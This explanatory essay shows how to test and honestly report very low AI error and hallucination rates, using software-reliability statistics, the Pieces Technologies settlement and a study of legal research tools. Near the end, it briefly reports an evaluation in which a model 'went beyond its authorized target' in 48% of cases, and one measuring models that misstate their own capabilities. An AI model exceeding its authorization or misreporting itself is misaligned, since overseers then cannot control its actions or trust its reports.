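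If the staff had not repaired the chatbot, a low error rate on the folder could have put an upper bound on the workload rate, but only if the folder held all the chatbot's failures from one pass through the traffic, or a random sample of them. The library's folder contains only the errors that somebody reported. Once the staff have changed the chatbot to fix its known failures, a low error rate on even a complete folder doesn't provide that bound.

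A repair can also cause new errors. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, warn that there is no limit to how much a bad fix could reduce a program's reliability. They see running the program for a long time afterwards without a failure caused by the fix as the only way to be confident in it. For the library, this means testing the repaired chatbot on a fresh random sample, because error-free trials from before the repair are evidence about the old version.

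The staff can still learn something about a known weakness if they define it broadly and test the repair on questions they did not use to make it. Suppose questions about public holidays make up 5% of the traffic, and the repaired chatbot correctly answers 300 random held-out holiday questions. Its error rate on holiday questions is then below 1%, so errors on those questions add less than 0.05 percentage points to the workload rate. The result sets no limit on errors in the other 95% of the traffic.

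Repeating the cycle of repair and testing makes it more likely that some test will be error-free by chance. Suppose a chatbot's true error rate is 1%, and the staff make ten repairs that don't change it, testing the chatbot on 300 new random questions after each one. Each test has a 4.9% chance of being error-free, so the chance that at least one of the ten is error-free is about 40%. Someone who sees only that test would conclude that the chatbot's error rate is below 1% and that the last repair worked.

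### What testing alone can't show

Software engineers had this argument decades ago about systems where a failure can kill people. In civil aviation, the usual requirement was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini asked what anyone could conclude if such a system had been tested without a single failure. For an observer with no other evidence, they calculated that after *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of getting through another *t* hours is

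*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

The observer can therefore give only even odds that the system will run without failure for as long again as it already has. Even odds on a billion failure-free hours would require a billion hours of failure-free testing first, or about 114,000 years.

The same reasoning applies to answers, with *n* clean trials in place of *t*₀. After 3,000 clean answers, the chance that the library's chatbot answers a month's 40,000 questions without an error is 3,000/43,000, or about 7%. A clean test can support a claim that errors are rare, but hardly ever a claim that users won't see one.

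Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered testing many copies at once. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, even 10,000 copies would run for an average of 114 years before the first failure. Fixing faults during the test doesn't shorten it enough either, because the most frequent faults appear first and the rarer ones take longer and longer to find. After 40 failures in one set of data that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time between failures, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

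Claims about hallucination are usually much less demanding. Supporting a claim that the rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 error-free trials, which a small team could check in a few months. Chatbots can also answer thousands of questions in parallel. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can demonstrate very high reliability for a system that receives few inputs in use and can be run much faster in tests. But they point out that testers must also check whether each output is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

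For degeneration, a program can do most of the checking, so a company with 300,000 different documents could realistically test a claim of "below 1 in 100,000". For factual errors, testing the same claim would take 50,000 hours of checking, or a year's work for about 28 people. An automated grader would be faster, but its own mistakes would limit what the test could show.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011) came to a similar conclusion when they revisited their argument in *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on*. They note that faster and cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. Doubts about the test itself then matter more, including whether the test oracle, which decides if an output is right, can be trusted. The lowest failure probability that testing can support depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required. They reject a common reading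 of their earlier paper, that testing can never support a probability below 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000.

Other engineers drew opposite conclusions from the same difficulty. Some thought it pointless to put probabilities on design faults and wanted better development practices instead. Others used the argument to defend certifying aircraft software without a statistical demonstration, since nobody could provide one. Littlewood and Strigini answer that neither side can show that its preferred practices make accidents rare enough without estimating how often they would happen.

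Another response is to combine testing with other evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference starts from a limited prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the error rate is at most 0.01%, and assumes the worst about everything that belief leaves open. Suppose a developer wants to claim a rate below 0.1%. In the worst case, the rate is exactly 0.01% if the belief is right and just above 0.1% if it is wrong. After *n* clean trials, the confidence in the claim is

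0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ / (0.9 × 0.9999ⁿ + 0.1 × 0.999ⁿ).

With this prior belief, the developer reaches 95% confidence after about 830 error-free trials, instead of the 3,000 that the rule of three requires. But a developer who starts with only 50% confidence needs about 3,270. The reduction therefore comes entirely from the strength of the prior belief, which the developer has to justify with evidence from outside the test.

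The method can also require more testing once failures occur. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) considers a case in which self-driving cars have caused 43 deaths. With the prior beliefs used there, the conservative method needs 10 to 20 times as many miles as the other methods to support the same claim.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. If the records show that the software failed but not whether it missed a danger or raised a false alarm, even a deliberately cautious analysis can make it look safer than the evidence justifies. The paper's analysis doesn't cover mistakes in deciding whether the software failed, so it would not account for grading errors in a hallucination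 test.

For language models, the most obvious source of prior confidence is the record of an earlier version. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) agrees that strong prior confidence could make the required testing feasible, but says that using data from earlier versions of machine-learned software is probably infeasible because the software's behaviour is so hard to explain. A developer who replaces the model and has no other evidence therefore has to start counting error-free trials again from zero.

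## How should a very low error rate be reported?

It takes about 300,000 error-free trials to support a claim of fewer than one error in 100,000 outputs. A Texas company advertised a rate that low for software that hospitals use, and the state's attorney general investigated.

### Fewer than 1 in 100,000 clinical summaries

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the software had generated more than 5.4 million summaries and that at least four major Texas hospitals used it. Pieces advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same limit.

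In September 2024, the Texas Attorney General announced a settlement with Pieces. His office said it had found that the metrics were probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals about the accuracy and safety of the software. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the settlement did not mention the safety of its products. It had rated the severity of errors on its own scale, and it pointed out that the industry has no standard one.

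Pieces paid no money in the settlement, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* (Singer, Hutnik and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the terms, which run for five years. Pieces must clearly explain what its accuracy metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them. It may not make unsubstantiated claims about its accuracy or testing, and it must tell customers about known risks and give them what they need to "monitor for patterns of inaccuracy". The settlement did not establish whether the advertised rate was right, and Pieces still stood by it.

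Pieces told Healthcare Dive that its system picks summaries at random, a second AI model flags any that may contain a severe hallucination, and a physician reviews the flagged ones. Random selection can produce a representative sample, but to judge the claim, a hospital would also need to know how many summaries the system picked and what share of severe hallucinations the second model catches. If the model catches half of them, Pieces would need about 600,000 summaries without a confirmed case to support the claim, instead of 300,000.

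If severe hallucinations are as rare as Pieces advertised, it is hard to measure how many of them the second model catches. At a rate below 1 in 100,000, the 5.4 million summaries would contain fewer than 54, so the company would have few natural examples to test the model on. The physicians also correct the errors they confirm, so hospitals need to know whether the rate counts errors before or after correction.

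The rate of severe hallucinations can be much lower than the overall hallucination rate. Suppose 1% of summaries contain a hallucination and one in 1,000 of those hallucinations is severe. Out of 100,000 summaries, 1,000 would contain a hallucination, but only one would contain a severe one. A hospital can interpret the severe rate only if it also knows the overall rate and how the company decides what is severe.

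### "Hallucination-free" legal research

Lawyers have faced sanctions for citing court cases that ChatGPT invented. Companies that sell legal research software responded with tools that search a legal database and pass the documents they find to a language model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". An executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival service Westlaw, said the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

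Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested three of these tools on 202 questions:

- 80 general research questions, including some from bar exams
- 70 questions about rules that vary between courts or had recently changed
- 30 simple factual questions, such as who wrote a court opinion
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with stealing sunlight from solar panels.

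The researchers publicly registered the questions before running them, so they could not choose questions based on the tools' answers. They report one exception, a question they had already tried. They ran the test between March and May 2024 and graded the answers by hand. Another person independently graded 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grade on 41.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained false information or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave correct information without citing sources for the key points. The last column below and the 18% for Ask Practical Law AI are calculated from the published figures.

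| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on about the same share of questions. But Ask Practical Law AI gave far fewer complete answers, and almost half of those contained a hallucination. A lawyer who compared only the overall hallucination rates would think the two tools were equally trustworthy.

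LexisNexis correctly stated in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of Ask Practical Law AI, but the difference comes almost entirely from incomplete answers. The company also said that it promises "not perfection" but that all linked citations are free of hallucinations.

That promise covers only linked citations. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it linked to a real case and attributed someone else's opinion to him. The citation is "hallucination-free" in the sense that the case exists, but the answer is false. They found similar confusion about the term at Thomson Reuters, where one executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and laws, while another used it for any plausible but completely false response.

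### Did the legal test represent ordinary use?

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), the company said that Ask Practical Law AI, the only one of its products in the original study, was not meant for researching cases and statutes. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) adds that the "nearly zero" remark was about Westlaw AI-Assisted Research. Magesh and colleagues report that the company refused them access to that product three times. It gave them access after they published their first results, and the product had the highest hallucination rate of the three products tested.

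Mike Dahn, who runs product management for Westlaw, replied that the questions included types that customers rarely or never ask. He wrote that Thomson Reuters had tested the product on hundreds of real research questions and found it about 90% accurate "based on how our customers use it". Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled any disagreements.

Dahn has a point about the questions. Magesh and colleagues made the test difficult on purpose, and they say that it doesn't give an unbiased estimate of how often lawyers encounter hallucinations. They are less careful in their abstract, where they write that the tools hallucinate "between 17% and 33% of the time". Stanford HAI's summary, *AI on Trial*, has a clearer headline because it refers to benchmarking queries.

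But the test isn't a typical failure set either, because its questions weren't selected for making a particular model fail. Trick questions don't explain the high error rates. The tools were most accurate on the false-premise questions, so removing those would probably have lowered overall accuracy. Hallucination rates were also high on general research questions, the tools' main use.

A difficult test can disprove a claim that a product never hallucinates, as long as the seller and the tester mean the same thing by "hallucinate", but not Thomson Reuters' 90% accuracy figure, which describes a different set of questions. Both results could be right. If one in seven of Westlaw customers' questions were as hard as those in the test, and the tool answered 42% of the hard questions and 98% of the rest accurately, its overall accuracy would be 90%.

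The 90% figure is harder to check, because Thomson Reuters doesn't say in its reply how it chose the questions, exactly how many there were, or what counted as accurate. If it tested 300 randomly chosen questions, the margin of error would be about ±3.4 percentage points. If its staff instead picked questions they considered typical, no margin of error would cover the effect of their choices. Even if the figure is right, one answer in ten was inaccurate or incomplete. The figure supports the "nearly zero" claim only if most of those answers had faults the company doesn't call hallucinations.

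An outside auditor could settle the dispute by drawing 1,000 customer questions at random from Westlaw's logs and grading the answers by the researchers' definitions. If 10% of the answers contained a hallucination, the margin of error would be about ±1.9 points. Thomson Reuters called for third-party evaluation of real-world use. The published rates can't settle the dispute because they describe products from spring 2024. LexisNexis had released a newer version of its product before the researchers finished.

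### Results quoted beyond their test

In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. The commission said the tool's advertised accuracy did not hold for general text. Such a gap is easy to miss if an advertisement gives the accuracy but not the kind of text it was measured on. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 95% of student essays but only 60% of product reviews. A shop that bought it to screen reviews because of the 95% figure would get wrong results for 40% of them.

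OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported in September 2026 that the model went beyond its authorized target in 0% of cases on a test where GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48%. Six days later, OpenAI added to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### What a report must state

Each of these disputes began with a figure that omitted information the reader needed. The table lists what a report of a low error rate should include and what can go wrong if each item is left out.

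| Item | What to state | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| population and dates | whose use the result describes, and when | a buyer applies a figure for essays to product reviews |
| selection | how the tester chose the inputs, and the mining model if there was one | readers take a difficult test for ordinary use |
| inputs and runs | the number of different inputs, and of runs on each | 200 inputs run ten times look like 2,000 separate tests |
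| unit and denominator | what the rate counts, and what the tester divided by | a real citation in a false answer counts as a success |
| abstentions | how often the system declined to answer | a tool that rarely answers looks reliable |
| tools and settings | the version, search tools, documents and reasoning effort | the result describes a product that customers don't use |
| grader | who judged the outputs, and how accurately | missed errors count as correct answers |
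| failures | the number found, and how many inputs they came from | 1 error in 500 looks like 100 errors in 50,000 |
| upper bound | the bound and its confidence level | no errors in 20 trials looks like no errors in 20,000 |
| severity | the definition of each level, and the count at each | a low rate of severe errors hides many others |
| tester | who ran the test, and who paid for it | the company publishes only its most flattering test |

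A company can test its own model honestly, and outsiders often can't measure the error rate in ordinary use because they can't see the user traffic. But a company that runs its own tests can choose which results to publish, so readers may suspect it of leaving out the bad ones. It can address that suspicion by announcing the test in advance, as Magesh and colleagues did, and committing to publish the result whatever it is.

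### Why a relative reduction needs its base rate

Companies often report an improvement as a percentage of the old error rate:

relative reduction = (old rate − new rate) / old rate.

The formula gives the same answer for very different products. All three improvements below are reductions of 75%.

| Old rate | New rate | Errors avoided per 100,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 2% | 6,000 |
| 0.4% | 0.1% | 300 |
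| 0.004% | 0.001% | 3 |

A user of the first product would notice the difference within days, but a user of the third might never notice it. The first product still makes an error in one answer out of 50, which readers can't tell from "75% fewer errors" alone.

OpenAI says in its launch post for Astra that in one evaluation the model was "three times less likely" than GPT-5.6 Sol to misstate its own capabilities, without giving either rate there. A table further down lists an internal hallucination benchmark on which Astra scored 4.2% and Sol 12.2%. The ratio is 2.9, so this may be the same evaluation, although OpenAI doesn't say so. If it is, Astra made eight fewer errors per 100 cases. Rates of 0.01% and 0.03% would also fit the description "three times less likely", but the difference would be only two errors per 10,000 cases.

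The base rate and the reduction must also come from the same kind of inputs. If a company's old model has a 1% error rate on its ordinary workload and the new model makes 60% fewer errors on a set of collected failures, the company can't conclude that the new model's error rate on that workload is 0.4%. The unit matters too, since GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 was 23% per claim but only 3% per response.

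A large percentage reduction can come from very few errors. The 87.6% reduction in degeneration that Cardoso and colleagues reported, for instance, was a drop from eight pages to one. Publishing both counts lets readers see how few errors were involved.

### "Near-zero hallucinations", rewritten

Suppose a company sells chatbots to public libraries and advertises the latest one, version 4, with the words "near-zero hallucinations". The claim could rest on a failure set or on a representative sample, and a reader can't tell which. If it rests on a failure set, an honest version might read:

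> In September 2026, the company tested version 4 on 400 questions that version 3 had answered wrongly. Library visitors had reported these errors between January and June, and the developers had used all 400 questions to repair version 4. The chatbot answered each question ten times, with document search on and the same settings visitors get. Of the 4,000 responses, 12 (0.3%) contained at least one false or unsupported statement, 160 (4%) declined to answer, and none degenerated. The 12 errors came from three questions. Two of the errors were severe, meaning they could have cost a visitor money. Two librarians who work for the company read every response and agreed on every error. In an earlier check, they had caught 190 of 200 known errors. If they missed 5% here too, the error rate on these 400 questions is below 0.52% with 95% confidence. This result does not show how often version 4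 makes errors in ordinary use.

The bound can use all 4,000 runs because it covers only these 400 questions. A library can also see from the statement that the repair mostly worked but three questions still get a wrong answer about four times in ten.

If the claim rests on a representative sample, the company could write:

> Version 4 of the chatbot gave 1.2 million replies to visitors of 60 public libraries in September 2026. An outside auditor paid by the company picked 6,000 of these replies at random. Each was the reply the visitor received, from a single run with document search on. Six replies (0.1%) contained at least one false or unsupported statement. One of the six errors was severe, meaning that it could have cost the visitor money. The chatbot declined to answer 480 questions (8%), so 0.11% of the replies that gave an answer contained an error. No reply degenerated. Two librarians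 who work for the auditor read all 6,000 replies and agreed on every error. In an earlier check, they had caught 190 of 200 known errors. If they missed 5% of errors here too, the error rate across all 1.2 million replies is below 0.21% with 95% confidence, and the rate of severe errors is below 0.09%.

This statement doesn't need a mining model, because nobody chose the replies for their errors. A library can also use it to estimate harm. After allowing for missed errors, the best estimate is about 1,260 wrong replies in the month, and the upper bound is about 2,500. The sample contained only one severe error, but that doesn't rule out as many as 1,000 in the month. Some libraries would accept that risk and others wouldn't, but they couldn't decide if the report said only "near-zero".

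### Is this too much detail for the public?

A marketing department could reasonably object that nobody will read three paragraphs in an advertisement. The full statement can go on a linked page, as long as the advertisement includes the facts that most affect what the number means. For the failure set, one sentence is enough:

> Version 4 gave wrong answers in 12 of 4,000 attempts at questions that version 3 had got wrong. This result does not measure version 4's error rate in ordinary use.

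For the representative sample, the sentence could be:

> An outside audit of 6,000 randomly chosen replies to library visitors in September 2026 found errors in six, so the error rate that month was probably about 0.1% and almost certainly below 0.3%.

The second sentence rounds the upper bound up and replaces the confidence level with ordinary words, which is acceptable if the exact figures are one click away. Both sentences leave out abstentions, settings and severity, but should include any of these that would change a buyer's decision. For example, if a chatbot declined to answer half of all questions, its maker should not advertise its low error rate without saying so.

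An exact count such as "six errors in 6,000 replies" may look worse than a competitor's vague promise of "near-zero hallucinations" because readers can see that the system made errors. Buyers can reduce that disadvantage by asking every seller to report its count in the same one-sentence form. If that sentence is too long for a banner, the company can leave out the claim and link to the audit.
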